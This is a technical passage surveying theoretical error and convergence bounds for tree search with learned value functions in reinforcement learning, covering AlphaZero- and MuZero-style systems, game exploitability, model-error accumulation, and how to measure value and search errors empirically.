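*How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) showed that this target can work badly with deep search. If the largest error of V̂ is e before the update, it can be (γ^m + γ^H)e afterwards. With γ = 0.99 and m = H = 5, the factor γ^m + γ^H is 1.90. At the same γ, if m and H are equal, both must be at least 69 to bring the factor below 1.

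The proof that the factor is exact uses a four-state task with γ = 0.9, H = 2 and m = 1. From state A, the program can move to D for a reward of 1 or to B for a reward of 1.9. D gives a reward of 1 at every step. B and C give no reward, and from B the program can stay or move to C. The optimal values are 10 in A and D and 0 in B and C. V̂ is −10 in B and 0 everywhere else, so its largest error is 10.

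In a two-step search from A, moving to D and staying there scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and so does moving to B and then to C. If the program breaks the tie in favour of B, the training target for A is 1.9 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.1. The true value is 10, so the largest error has grown from 10 to 17.1.

The search had already found the way from B to C and so scored B as 0, but the target uses the network's original −10 instead.

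An update that can increase the error does not necessarily make training diverge. In this example, the next round reduces the largest error to 8.1. Efroni and colleagues say they did not prove that the method fails to converge, and it did converge in their noise-free tests on a grid world with γ = 0.97. In those tests, it needed up to about ten times as many simulator calls as their alternative.

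### Backing up the value that the search found

Their alternative replaces V̂(s_m) in the target with (T^(H−1)V̂)(s_m), the value that H − 1 steps of search assign to s_m. A search to depth H already computes these values for the states one step below its root. In the example, the target for A becomes 1.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.9, and the largest error falls to 8.1, which is γ² times the original 10.

The error shrinks by a factor of γ^H for any m if, in every state, taking one action from the new policy and valuing the next state with T^(H−1)V̂ gives at least the current state's value under T^(H−1)V̂. Subtracting a large enough constant from V̂ at the start ensures this without changing any choice of action.

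When the researchers added random errors of up to 0.3 to the values in the grid world, this method usually produced better policies after 4 million simulator calls. The advantage was largest for small m. With large m, the two methods are nearly the same because γ^m is close to zero.

Efroni and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero could improve by using the search's values in this way. However, their result about growing errors hardly applies to AlphaGo Zero, because its value target is the final outcome of the game. In effect, m is the rest of the game, and V̂ does not enter the target. The result matters more for programs that bootstrap, as MuZero does on Atari games. MuZero's target there combines ten steps of rewards with the value from a search rather than the raw network value, which is close to the proposed remedy.

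### The loss that remains after many rounds

Now suppose the network's values can differ from their targets by up to δ, the evaluation error, in any state, and the search can choose actions that score up to ε_s less than the best one. The evaluation error differs from the value error ε_v because, with full rollouts, the target is the value of the program's own policy, not V*.

If V̂ is within δ of V^π, one action of the new policy can fall short by 2γ^H δ + ε_s, for the same reason as in the one-step loss bound. The program may repeat this mistake at every step, so

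new loss ≤ γ^H × old loss + (2γ^H δ + ε_s)/(1 − γ).

Over many rounds the influence of the first policy fades, and the errors add up to a geometric series:

long-run loss ≤ (2γ^H δ + ε_s) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^H)).

Efroni and colleagues proved this bound for their method with any rollout length m. When H = 1 and there is no search error, it becomes 2γδ/(1 − γ)², the classical bound for approximate policy iteration. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on learned control, also states this classical bound.

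This bound is larger than the bound for a fixed V̂ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ^H), because errors from earlier rounds persist. With γ = 0.99, δ = 1 and no search error, the bound at depth 1 is 19,800, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100. The bound drops below 100 at depth 110, compared with depth 69 for a fixed network with ε_v = 1. The difference almost disappears at greater depths, and the bound falls below 10 at depth 303, compared with depth 299 for the fixed network.

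δ is easier to estimate than ε_v because estimating it does not require knowing V*. A tester can play games with the current policy from a sample of states and compare the results with V̂. However, the theorem still requires the largest error over all states, which the tester cannot determine from a sample.

Without discounting, δ must be smaller for the bound to be useful. For a one-player task of 75 decisions, searched exhaustively to depth 5, the same argument gives a long-run loss of at most 1,050δ. If results lie between −1 and +1, the loss can't exceed 2 anyway, so the bound is informative only if δ is below about 0.002.

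### Moving only part of the way to the new policy

Policy iteration replaces the old policy completely, but a few steps of training move a network only part of the way towards the search's policy. This is harmless with one step of lookahead and an exact V^π, because any mixture of π and the greedy policy is then at least as good as π. With more than one step of lookahead (H > 1), only replacing π completely guarantees improvement in every MDP, as Efroni, Dalal and colleagues proved in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

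Their example is a tightrope. The old policy stays on the ground, which is worth 0, and would fall if placed on the rope. Suppose crossing is worth 1 and falling is worth −2, without discounting. Two steps of lookahead find the new policy, which steps onto the rope and crosses it. A walker who follows either policy with equal probability at each step eventually steps onto the rope and then falls half the time, for an average of −0.5. The mixture beats staying on the ground only if the new policy has a weight above two thirds.

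AlphaZero may avoid the fall because it searches again before each move.

### Linear value functions can diverge

The long-run bound assumes that δ stays bounded, but fitting a value function can make δ grow without limit. Winnicki and colleagues studied this for linear functions, where V̂ is a weighted sum of numbers, called features, that describe each state. In each round, their program computes targets for some states and fits the weights to them by least squares. The targets use the values found by search, as Efroni and colleagues recommend.

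Their example of divergence has two states and one weight θ. The feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so V̂ is θ in state 1 and 2θ in state 2. From either state, the program can move to either state. The reward per step is 0.1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, with γ = 0.9. The best policy always moves to state 1, and the optimal values are 1 for state 1 and 0.9 for state 2.

Start with θ = 1, H = 1 and m = 1. As long as θ is positive, state 2 looks better and the program always moves there. The targets are y₁ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 2θ for state 1 and y₂ = 0.9 × 2θ for state 2. Least squares gives

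new θ = (y₁ + 2y₂)/5 = 0.02 + 1.08θ.

The weight grows by more than 8 per cent in every round and reaches about 2,750 after 100 rounds, although no policy in this task has a value above 1.

The factor 1.08 is (6/5)γ with γ = 0.9. With rollouts of length m and search of depth H, the factor becomes (6/5)γ^(m+H−1), and the weight grows without limit if the factor exceeds 1. To prevent this, m + H − 1 must be at least 2 for γ = 0.9 and at least 19 for γ = 0.99.

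Depth and rollout length count equally in this condition, but they affect the policy differently. With m = 2 and H = 1, the weight settles at about 0.71. State 2 still looks better, so the program stays there forever and loses 0.9. With m = 1 and H = 2, the weight settles at about 2.64, which makes both values far too high, but the policy is optimal. Both relevant plans end in state 2, so the errors cancel, and the search picks the plan that collects 0.1 on the way. Convergence of the values therefore shows little about how good the policy is.

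### The bound for linear functions

In the general theorem, a number F replaces 6/5. It measures how much the fit can amplify errors: if no target changes by more than 1, no fitted value changes by more than F. The condition is

m + H − 1 > log F / log(1/γ).

The theorem also requires rewards between 0 and 1, and in every round the features of the evaluated states must determine all the weights. The long-run loss is then at most

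(2γ^H D + ε_s) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^H)), where

D = [F(γ^m + γ^(m+H−1))/(1 − γ) + δ_app + F·ε_w] / (1 − Fγ^(m+H−1)).

This is the bound of Efroni and colleagues with D in place of δ. The parts of D have different causes:

| Term | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| F(γ^m + γ^(m+H−1))/(1 − γ) | Rollouts stop after m steps | Longer rollouts |
| δ_app | The fit misses a policy's value even with exact targets | Better features |
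| F·ε_w | Noise of up to ε_w in the targets | More rollouts per state |
| 1 − Fγ^(m+H−1) in the denominator | Part of each round's error enters the next round | Longer rollouts or deeper search |

For γ = 0.9, H = 5, m = 10 and F = 6/5, with no other errors, the bound is about 275. The largest possible loss is 10, so the bound is vacuous even though the condition for convergence holds easily. Increasing the rollout length m to 50 steps lowers the bound to about 3.0. If the features then approximate some policy's values with an error of 0.1, the bound rises by 2.9.

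Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which does not solve the least-squares problem exactly. For a linear function trained by gradient descent, the sufficient condition in the paper has 2F in place of F. With F = 6/5, the condition holds when m + H − 1 is at least 9 for γ = 0.9 and at least 88 for γ = 0.99. The number of gradient steps required per round grows logarithmically with the number of states.

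### Learning only from visited states

In these analyses the program chooses which states to evaluate, but a program that learns from its own games gets data only for the states its policy leads it to. In their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the convergence of one such method "one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning".

Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved convergence for a version with deep search. In each round the program follows the lookahead policy along a single path. For every state on the path, it moves the stored value part of the way towards the observed return, and it leaves all other states unchanged. The values converge to V* with probability 1 if the steps shrink at a suitable rate and

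γ^(H−1) · [1 + 2(1 + γ^m)/(1 − γ)] < 1.

When the inequality holds, every expected target is closer to V* than the worst current estimate is, so each update helps on average, whichever policy produced the path. With very long rollouts, the inequality holds only if the search depth is at least 30 for γ = 0.9 and 529 for γ = 0.99. The proof assumes exhaustive search, which at depth 30 means searching about a billion action sequences even with only two actions.

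Every state must also have a positive probability of being the starting state, or at least a fixed minimum probability of being visited. All Go games start from the empty board, and a strong program may never reach most positions.

The theorem assumes that the program stores a separate value for each state. Winnicki and Srikant extend it to linear features, where the program ends up near the optimum rather than at it. For γ = 0.9, H = 50 and long rollouts, the long-run loss is at most about 0.13 times the approximation error of the features.

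### A sample bound for nearest neighbours

The results above take the search error or the approximation error as given. Shah and colleagues derived both for a complete training loop by combining their search theorem with a simple form of learning. In each round, the program draws states uniformly at random, runs MCTS from each and records the root values. It covers the state space with small balls and estimates the value of any state by averaging the recorded values in its ball. MCTS in the next round uses these estimates at its leaves.

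The theorem assumes that states are points in a d-dimensional unit cube, that transitions are deterministic, and that V* is Lipschitz, meaning that the values of two states differ by at most a constant C times the distance between them. The expected value error ε_v then falls to ε after about ε^(−(d+4)) simulated transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms. This result bounds the largest error over all states, so it can be used directly in the loss bound.

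The exponent has three sources. Covering the cube takes about ε^(−d) balls of radius proportional to ε. Averaging out the noise takes about ε^(−2) searches per ball, and each search needs about ε^(−2) simulations to reach an error of ε.

Little of this data requirement is specific to the method. The paper also shows that, for any algorithm, some deterministic task requires at least about ε^(−(d+2)) transitions. For d = 2 and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is ten thousand transitions, compared with a million for the method.

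A Go board has 361 points. With one coordinate per point, d is 361, and reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 10^365 transitions. The lower bound is about 10^363. Each point is empty, black or white, so there are only 3^361 arrangements of stones, or about 10^172, and a table with an entry for each would be far smaller than the training set.

The smoothness assumption explains why the method does so badly here. If an empty point is coded as 0.5 and the two colours as 0 and 1, a single stone can turn a lost position into a won one, changing the value by 2 over a distance of 0.5, so C is at least 4. Balls small enough to guarantee an error of 0.1 then contain only one position each, so the program learns nothing about one position from another.

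The lower bound applies to the hardest smooth task in d dimensions, not to Go in particular. A neural network may do much better by exploiting regularities, such as local patterns that recur across the board, but the theorem does not account for them.

### Assuming the accuracy instead of deriving it

In *Feedback-Based Tree Search for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Ekwedike and Liu (2018) allow general classes of value and policy functions, including neural networks, but assume much of what Shah and colleagues prove. They assume that any desired accuracy can be reached with high probability by running enough simulations, and that training finds the best fit to the data within each class.

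Their program fits a value function to complete rollouts of the current policy. It then runs MCTS from a batch of sampled states, scoring each leaf by a short rollout followed by the learned value. Finally it fits a new policy to the search results. After K rounds with depth H, the loss averaged over starting states is, with high probability, at most

B(B′D_V + D_π) + γ^(KH) × (loss of the first policy) + ε.

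More rounds shrink the second term, and more data and simulations shrink ε, but the first term remains. D_V is the average error of the best available value function for whichever policy is hardest to evaluate. D_π is the corresponding error of the best available policy function in imitating the search. Only richer function classes reduce these two numbers.

The factors B and B′ are built from concentrability coefficients, which here cover the states that any sequence of policies could reach. Even if these states match the training data perfectly, B is 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000 for γ = 0.99. An imitation error D_π of 0.001 then contributes 10 to the bound.

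Jiang and colleagues tested the method on one-on-one battles in the video game *King of Glory*. After seven rounds of 50 games, their agent beat four others trained by different methods. It was only slightly better on average than a version without rollouts at the leaves, which resembles AlphaGo Zero. These results do not test the theorem, because the paper states it for two actions while the game has 22, and the researchers trained the networks with different loss functions from those in the analysis. They left self-play to future work.

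### What is missing for deep networks and self-play

The closest recent result comes from Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Simultaneous AlphaZero*, a paper on games in which both players move at once. In each training round, their program draws new states from a fixed distribution μ, searches from each and refits the value function. After K rounds, the average value error over μ is, with high probability, at most

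ρ^K × (initial error) + (ε_search + ε_fit)(1 − ρ^K)/(1 − ρ),

which improves with training if ρ is below 1.

This theorem also applies to value functions that are neither linear nor nearest-neighbour, such as neural networks. If the program minimizes the average absolute error, ε_fit is the training error plus a term that depends on κ, the length in bits of the shortest description of the network. If each error is between 0 and 1 and κ is a million bits, reducing this term to 0.01 takes about 3.5 billion sampled states per round. Networks with tens of millions of weights would require many more states unless they compress very well.

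Becker and Sunberg say they have no guarantee for the version that generates its states by self-play, although they used that version in their experiments. It outperformed search without a learned value function in a pursuit game and a satellite-tracking task. Their theory also relies on asymptotic results for the search, so it does not give a usable number of simulations.

For AlphaZero, the largest gap concerns which states appear in the training data. Suppose a sequence of sacrifices wins, but the network scores every position along it as lost and the search is too shallow to find the win. The program avoids the sequence, so its games contain no evidence against the network's estimate, and the mistake can persist even when the training error is zero. Exploration noise helps only if it leads to the right positions often enough. If the winning line requires five unlikely moves, each with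 a probability of 1 per cent, it occurs on average once in 10 billion games, whereas AlphaGo Zero's first run had 4.9 million. A convergence theorem would need a lower bound on how often self-play visits every position that matters, or a proof that the network evaluates unvisited positions correctly.

No such proof exists for deep networks, nor is there a known limit, like F for linear functions, on how much training amplifies errors. Winnicki and colleagues point out that some theories approximate neural networks by linear functions of fixed features. Their analysis might extend to neural networks this way, but they say this needs further work. AlphaZero also trains on positions from a replay buffer, a store of recent games played by a mixture of policies, so its targets partly reflect the play of earlier networks.

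Results about repeated policy improvement have the same gap. To prove that their variance-aware update converges, Oren and colleagues show that the policy concentrates on the best actions once the action values settle. This step requires errors that are independent from round to round, but a network's errors are not, because each round starts from the previous round's weights and much of the same data. If the network overvalues a type of position in one round, it may well do so in the next, and averaging over rounds does not remove the error.

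Finally, a complete result would need the missing bound on ε_s for PUCT to hold while the prior and values change from round to round.

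## Adapting the bounds to opponents and to learned models

The loss bounds so far assume a fixed environment that the search can simulate exactly. In a board game, the program faces an opponent who can adapt to its weaknesses. MuZero searches with a learned model, so its simulations may be wrong as well as its value estimates.

### Minimax values and exploitability

If we treat a particular opponent as part of the environment, V* is the value of the best response to that opponent, and a bound on the loss does not carry over to other opponents. Suppose a program can either force a draw or set a trap that wins against two of the opponent's three replies and loses against the third. The trap is worth 1/3 against an opponent who replies at random, which makes it better than the draw, but it loses against a strong opponent.

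A guarantee against every opponent needs the minimax value, the result for the program if both sides play perfectly. From here on, V* means this value when we discuss games. The Bellman operator T takes the maximum over actions where the program moves and the minimum where the opponent moves. Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* that two minima, like two maxima, differ by at most the largest difference between matching terms. Each application of T therefore still multiplies the bound on the largest error by γ. A search to depth H multiplies it by γ^H, counting each player's move as one step.

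The exploitability of a policy π is its loss against the opponent who does best against it:

exploitability of π at s = V*(s) − min over opponents σ of V^(π,σ)(s).

The single-agent loss bound carries over with a small change. Each of the program's moves gives up at most 2γ^H ε_v + ε_s, as before. The opponent's moves cannot make matters worse, because the opponent's best move leaves the minimax value unchanged and any other move raises it. If the players alternate, the program can make a mistake only at every second step, so

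exploitability ≤ (2γ^H ε_v + ε_s)/(1 − γ²).

For γ = 0.99, this is about half the single-agent bound. In an undiscounted game where the program makes N decisions, the bound is N(2ε_v + ε_s), and it holds against every opponent.

### Wins, draws and losses

Suppose a game can end only in −1, 0 or +1, V̂ is off by at most e < 1/2 at every leaf, and the search is exhaustive to some depth, however small. Then, if the game ends, the program always gets at least the best result it could have forced from the starting position.

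This follows from the action-gap condition. Taking maxima and minima does not enlarge the largest error, so the search scores every move within e of its minimax value. All minimax values are whole numbers, so a worse move is worth at least 1 less than the best one. The gap therefore exceeds 2e, and the search picks a best move.

The program therefore never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. If the opponent makes a mistake, V* rises, and the program keeps the higher value. With a search error, the condition becomes 2e + ε_s < 1. The limit of 1/2 is exact because if the network gives both a won and a drawn position a value of 0.5, the two moves tie and the program may choose the draw.

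The game has to end because otherwise a program could preserve a win forever without winning. In a chess endgame, moving a rook back and forth may keep the position won, so all these moves have the same value. To prevent endless play, a game of chess is drawn after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. V* must then take this rule into account. A position that would be won without this rule is a draw if too few moves remain, and the network has to evaluate it to within 1/2.

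AlphaZero's network learns to predict the results of the program's games against itself. In a won position, even a perfect fit therefore meets the condition only if the program averages more than 0.5 in such games from there. If it wins 40 per cent of them and draws the rest, the correct prediction is 0.4, while the position's true value is 1, so the error is 0.6.

The argument also fails in games with dice, because their minimax values need not be whole numbers. The contraction survives, since a chance event only averages the values that follow it. If there are too many outcomes to examine, a program can sample c of them for each move. Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues (2013), in *Monte Carlo *-Minimax Search*, extended the guarantee for sparse sampling to this case. With A actions and results between −1 and +1, the estimated depth-d value of a position is within λd of the true depth-d value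 with probability at least

1 − (2cA)^d · exp(−λ²c/2).

With ten moves and a depth of 4, getting within 0.1 with 95 per cent probability takes about 205,000 samples per move, and the tree has more than 10^25 leaves. Lanctot and colleagues found that surprisingly small values of c worked well in practice, which the theorem does not explain.

### A training loop for turn-based games

The 2020 paper also extends the convergence theorem for fixed-depth MCTS to turn-based games. Its training loop, Explore-Improve-Supervise, searches from random states and averages the results within small regions, like the single-agent loop with nearest neighbours. But in each sampled state, it runs a separate search of n simulations below every legal move. It records the best resulting value and a policy that gives each move a probability proportional to exp(estimate/τ), where τ is a temperature.

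The search uses a polynomial bonus. It selects the action with the highest average plus bonus on the program's turns and the one with the lowest average minus bonus on the opponent's turns. The expected error of each root move's estimate is then at most γ^H ε_v + O(1/√n).

Because each move has its own search, this limits the error for every root move, whereas the single-agent theorem covers only the root value. Suppose there are K moves, and the expected error of each estimate is at most e. If the program picks the move with the best estimate, its shortfall is at most the sum of the errors for the best move and the chosen move. That is at most the sum of all K errors, so the expected shortfall is at most Ke. Searching each move separately takes K times as many simulations.

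Adding an opponent doesn't change the bounds on the number of simulated transitions needed for a value error of ε. This loop needs about ε^(−(d+4)), and any algorithm needs at least ε^(−(d+2)). The proof of the lower bound uses a game in which neither player's choices affect the rewards, so the bound reflects the difficulty of estimating a function from noisy samples.

Averaging within regions can multiply the error of the records by up to 4, so the proof guarantees progress only if the search cuts the error by more than a factor of 4. With γ = 0.99, this requires a search depth of about 138, even with unlimited simulations.

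The theorem also assumes deterministic moves, and values and policies that vary smoothly between states. Shah and colleagues only sketch how the MCTS proof extends to games, by listing the steps that change. The extension still requires a unique best action at every node, but in board games several moves are often tied for best. Their general theorem allows other learning methods, including neural networks, if the method extends the accuracy of the training data to all states. They write that a complete proof of this for deep networks "seems beyond the reach of existing techniques".

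### Simultaneous moves

When both players choose at the same time, a deterministic policy can be a serious weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows a program always plays rock can win every round. The best policy is the mixed strategy that picks each action with probability 1/3, which has an exploitability of zero. AlphaZero's match rule of playing the most visited move would therefore be a mistake here, even after a perfect search.

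Becker and Sunberg adapted AlphaZero to such games. At each state, a payoff table lists the reward plus the discounted next value for each pair of actions. The backed-up value is the highest average payoff that the maximizing player can guarantee with a mixed strategy. If no entry in the table changes by more than x, neither does this value, so an exact search to depth H still multiplies the bound on the largest error by γ^H.

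The search uses regret matching to approximate the best mixed strategies. An action's regret is how much more it would have earned so far than the strategies actually used. In each round, both players choose actions in proportion to their positive regrets. In a single table with payoffs between −1 and +1 and three actions per player, a player's average regret after t rounds is at most 3.46/√t. After 4,800 rounds this is 0.05, so if both players use their average strategies, neither can gain more than 0.1 by switching. This guarantee doesn't cover the strategies used in the latest round.

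In a tree, the search also has to keep exploring, so each player chooses uniformly at random with a small probability x. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the strategies in a tree of depth D eventually come within about 2D(D + 1)x of equilibrium. For D = 5 and x = 0.05 this bound is 3, which guarantees nothing because payoffs differ by at most 1. A bound of 0.1 requires x to be at most about 0.0017. The equilibrium is that of the depth-D game with V̂ at the leaves, so errors in V̂ add to the exploitability in the full game.

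Their end-to-end bound on the value error after training includes a search error equal to the range of payoffs times Dx, plus a margin that vanishes with more simulations. For D = 5, x = 0.05 and payoffs between −1 and +1, the bound includes an error of 0.5 however long the search runs.

The bound also requires ρ, the factor by which each round of training multiplies the old error, to be below 1. This is much stricter than it looks. ρ is γ^D times a factor C, which measures how far D steps of play can concentrate the sampled states. To compute C, one adds up the densities of the states reached by every possible sequence of joint actions. Each density averages 1 over the sampling distribution. With J joint actions per step the sum averages J^D, so its maximum is at least J^D. If the bound averages the pth power of the errors, it follows that

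ρ ≥ (γ · J^(1/p))^D.

In the experiments each player has three actions, so J is 9. For average absolute errors, where p = 1, ρ can be below 1 only if γ is below 1/9. With γ = 0.99, p must be at least 219 for ρ to be below 1. The theorem's bound also includes the pth root of the sampling error. If errors lie between 0 and 1, reducing this term to 0.1 would then take more than 10^438 sampled states per round.

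A version of the bound for the largest error has ρ = γ^D and avoids this problem, but it requires a bound on the largest fitting error over all states, which cannot be established from a sample. Neither version bounds the exploitability of the policy the program plays.

Becker and Sunberg measured exploitability in a small pursuit game of depth five. They used NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. Starting the search from regrets and strategies saved from a related game reduced NashConv from 0.251 to 0.150, averaged over 32 trials. Once errors in the saved quantities reached 0.2, starting from them increased NashConv instead.

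For the larger games, the only results are comparisons between programs. In the larger pursuit game, two trained versions of the program each beat search without a learned value function by an average of 0.60 points. One of the two also beat the other by 0.05, so equal results against a third opponent did not mean equal strength.

### Beating earlier versions

Suppose a training run for rock-paper-scissors starts with a program that always plays rock. The next version always plays paper, the third always plays scissors, and the fourth returns to rock. Each new version beats its predecessor in every round and would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55 per cent test for new networks, but it can lose every round to the right opponent. Choosing among the first three versions with equal probability in each round gives an exploitability of zero.

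A similar weakness can persist in turn-based games even if a program beats all its predecessors. If there are 1,000 ways to attack a program and earlier versions tried only ten, the newest version may defend perfectly against those ten and lose to all the others.

A match against one opponent σ gives only a lower limit, because

exploitability ≥ V*(s) − V^(π,σ)(s).

An upper limit has to cover all opponents. In a small game, one can freeze the program and compute the best response to it exactly, as a one-player task. This is infeasible in Go. Researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs by training an opponent against the frozen program, but a failed attempt does not show that no opponent can beat the program.

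### How errors in a learned model accumulate

A learned model predicts the reward and the next state for each action. Let ε_r be the largest error in a predicted reward, and ε_p the largest difference in V* between a predicted next state and the real one. One step in the model then adds an error of at most ε_m = ε_r + γε_p.

Let E_H be the largest error in the values that an exhaustive search to depth H computes with this model. Errors one step later count γ times as much, so E_H ≤ γE_(H−1) + ε_m. Starting from E_0 = ε_v, this gives

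E_H ≤ γ^H ε_v + ε_m(1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)).

The search scores every action within E_H of its true value, so the loss is at most (2E_H + ε_s)/(1 − γ).

Unlike the error in V̂, the model error does not disappear with depth. As H grows, E_H approaches ε_m/(1 − γ), and the loss bound approaches 2ε_m/(1 − γ)² plus the search term. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, ε_m must be at most 0.0005 per step to bring the first term down to 10.

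If ε_m is the same at every depth, the bound on E_H falls with each extra step when ε_v is above ε_m/(1 − γ) and rises when ε_v is below it, so the best depth is either the shortest or the longest available. An intermediate depth is best when the model's errors grow along a plan, which is common because each prediction starts from the previous one.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the standard argument. Suppose the model's prediction from a real state is off by at most ε₁, and the model magnifies any difference between two input states by a factor of at most L. After k steps the predicted state is at most

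ε₁(1 + L + … + L^(k−1))

away from the real one. With ε₁ = 0.01, this is 0.1 after ten steps if L = 1, and 1.13 if L = 1.5. Wrong states also lead to wrong rewards. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that the resulting error in the total reward can grow with the square of the planning depth, while the reward model's own error grows only linearly.

For example, let γ = 0.9 and ε_v = 1, and let the model error start at 0.02 and grow by about 11 per cent per step. This growth exactly offsets the discount, so every step adds 0.02 and the error bound is 0.02H + 0.9^H. The table compares this bound with the one for a model error that stays at 0.02.

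| Depth H | Growing model error | Constant model error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 0.672 |
| 16 | 0.505 | 0.348 |
| 30 | 0.642 | 0.234 |
| 50 | 1.005 | 0.204 |

With growing errors, the bound is lowest at depth 16, and at depth 50 it is worse than the bound for using V̂ without search. Even at depth 16, the resulting loss bound is 10.1, which is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because no policy can then lose more than 10. Choosing a depth this way therefore requires measuring how the model's error changes with depth, not just its one-step error.

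In board games γ is 1, so the error bound becomes ε_v + Hε_m and rises with every step. The win-draw-loss guarantee then requires ε_v + Hε_m to be below 1/2. If ε_v is 0.3 and ε_m is 0.01, the guarantee holds only up to depth 19. MuZero's search also uses the network to evaluate finished games, which AlphaZero scores exactly from the rules.

### A planning bound for MuZero-style search

Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, give a bound that combines these errors with the number of simulations. Their program uses a MuZero-style search to choose subgoals, such as a region to visit on a delivery route, and another policy carries them out. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen subgoal falls short of the best one by at most

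2γ^H ε_v + 2(ε_r + γLε_z)(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) + 2c·R_H·√(log(K/δ)/N_min).

Here ε_z is the average distance between predicted and real next states in the network's internal representation, taken at the state and subgoal where that average is largest. L limits how fast the optimal value changes with distance in that representation, K is the number of subgoals, R_H is the largest possible return over H decisions, and c is an unspecified constant. The first two terms equal 2E_H when ε_p = Lε_z.

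The third term depends on N_min, the number of visits to the least visited subgoal at the root. PUCT may give an unpromising action one visit out of 800, or none. With ten subgoals, δ = 0.05 and a single visit, the term is 4.6c·R_H, which makes the bound vacuous unless c is below about 0.2. Wang and colleagues restate the bound in terms of the total number of simulations, but they assume that every subgoal gets at least a fixed share of them, which PUCT does not ensure.

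They also assume without proof that the search's estimates concentrate around their averages at this rate. The proof attributes the whole difference between an average estimate and the best plan's score in the model to errors at the leaves. But MCTS also averages over simulations of inferior actions, so its estimates can be too low even if every leaf value is exact. The theorem therefore shows how model errors enter the bound, but it relies on assumptions about PUCT's search error.

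Planning itself helped their program. On a routing task with 500 locations, it scored 31.6 on average, compared with 15.9 when a policy without lookahead chose the subgoals.

### How accurate MuZero's model is

MuZero trains its model only to predict rewards, values and search probabilities, not to reproduce the next screen or board. In theory this can be enough, because a model that gives the correct value for every deterministic policy supports optimal planning, whatever its internal states look like.

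In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2024), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how close trained agents come to this. They trained 30 agents on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, 30 on the spacecraft game Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. They then compared the rewards that each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards from the real environment.

The predictions were nearly exact for the agent's own policy over short horizons, but the errors grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested (5 or 10 steps). For other action sequences, the errors were larger the less likely the agent was to choose them. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors in predicting the results of the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits improvement, because a search cannot find a better policy if the model predicts that policy's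 results incorrectly.

To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues replaced the value network at the leaves with random playouts in the model. They also ran the search with a uniform prior instead of the learned one. With the uniform prior, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior, planning improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the real environment did. It did not improve on the prior in Breakout.

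The prior seems to help partly by keeping the search where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, simulated trajectories had smaller errors with the learned prior than with the uniform one. However, a search can improve on the prior only by choosing actions that the prior makes less likely, and the model is less reliable for those actions.

For the same reason, errors measured in a program's own games are likely to understate ε_r and ε_p, which must cover every action the search considers. A tester should also force the program to take actions with low prior probability and compare the model's predictions with what actually happens, separately for each number of steps ahead. The errors may differ in size in other tasks, since He and colleagues tested three small environments and no board games.

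## Testing the assumptions on a real system

The loss bound depends on the value error ε_v and the search error ε_s, and the condition for an optimal choice also depends on the action gap. A tester can measure all three in a solved game, where an exact solver gives V* for any position. Without such a solver, the tester can measure errors only relative to a stronger reference, such as a much longer search.

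### Measuring the errors

To measure value error, the tester runs the network and the solver on the same positions and records |V̂ − V*|. The theorems use the largest error, but grouping the errors by how often training visited each position is also useful, because errors are usually largest in rarely visited positions. Many networks output a win probability w instead of a value between −1 and +1, which converts to V̂ = 2w − 1. If a network gives a won position a 40 per cent chance of winning, then V̂ = −0.2 and V* = 1, so the error is 1.2.

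Only errors at the leaves can mislead the search, so the program should log the positions that the search passes to the network, and the tester should run the solver on a sample of them. Positions from complete games can't replace this sample, because the search also evaluates moves that neither player would make.

The solver scores every legal move, which gives the action gap. If the tester has only estimates, each accurate to within e, and the highest estimate exceeds the next by g, the true gap is at least g − 2e. When g is below 2e, the two moves may be equally good, or the estimates may put them in the wrong order.

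To measure search error, the tester saves a position and lets the program choose a move b with its usual number of simulations. The tester then searches the position exhaustively to depth H with the same network or, if that is too slow, runs a search with perhaps 100 times as many simulations. This longer search chooses a move a. It may have visited b only a few times, so the tester searches below a and b separately and uses the difference between their values to estimate the search error. All these searches must stop at depth H. Otherwise the longer ones also look further ahead, and the comparison mixes search error with value error. The estimate can still be too low, because a long search can miss the same good move as a short one.

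### What a sample can show

If a tester draws N positions independently and finds no error above some threshold, then with 95 per cent confidence, the probability that another position drawn in the same way has such an error is at most about 3/N. For 10,000 positions, this limit is 0.03 per cent. If the sample reflects how often the program meets each position, at most about 2.3 per cent of games with 75 decisions contain such an error.

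The largest error found in the sample is only a lower limit on the largest error overall. A Go board has about 10^172 arrangements of stones, so even if a billion drawn uniformly showed no large errors, about 10^163 others could still have them. An opponent can also change how often each position occurs, and needs only one such position that it can reach reliably.

A sample of positions gives a worst-case bound on the error only if we assume something about the positions that weren't sampled, for example that the error changes slowly from one position to the next. This assumption is hard to justify in Go, where a single stone can reverse the result.

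### Optimal play with a poor value network

Tic-tac-toe has few enough positions to check them all. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on 500,000 games with 25 simulations per move. They played the trained programs against a perfect opponent, as both first and second player. They also compared the network's value with the true value in every legal position.

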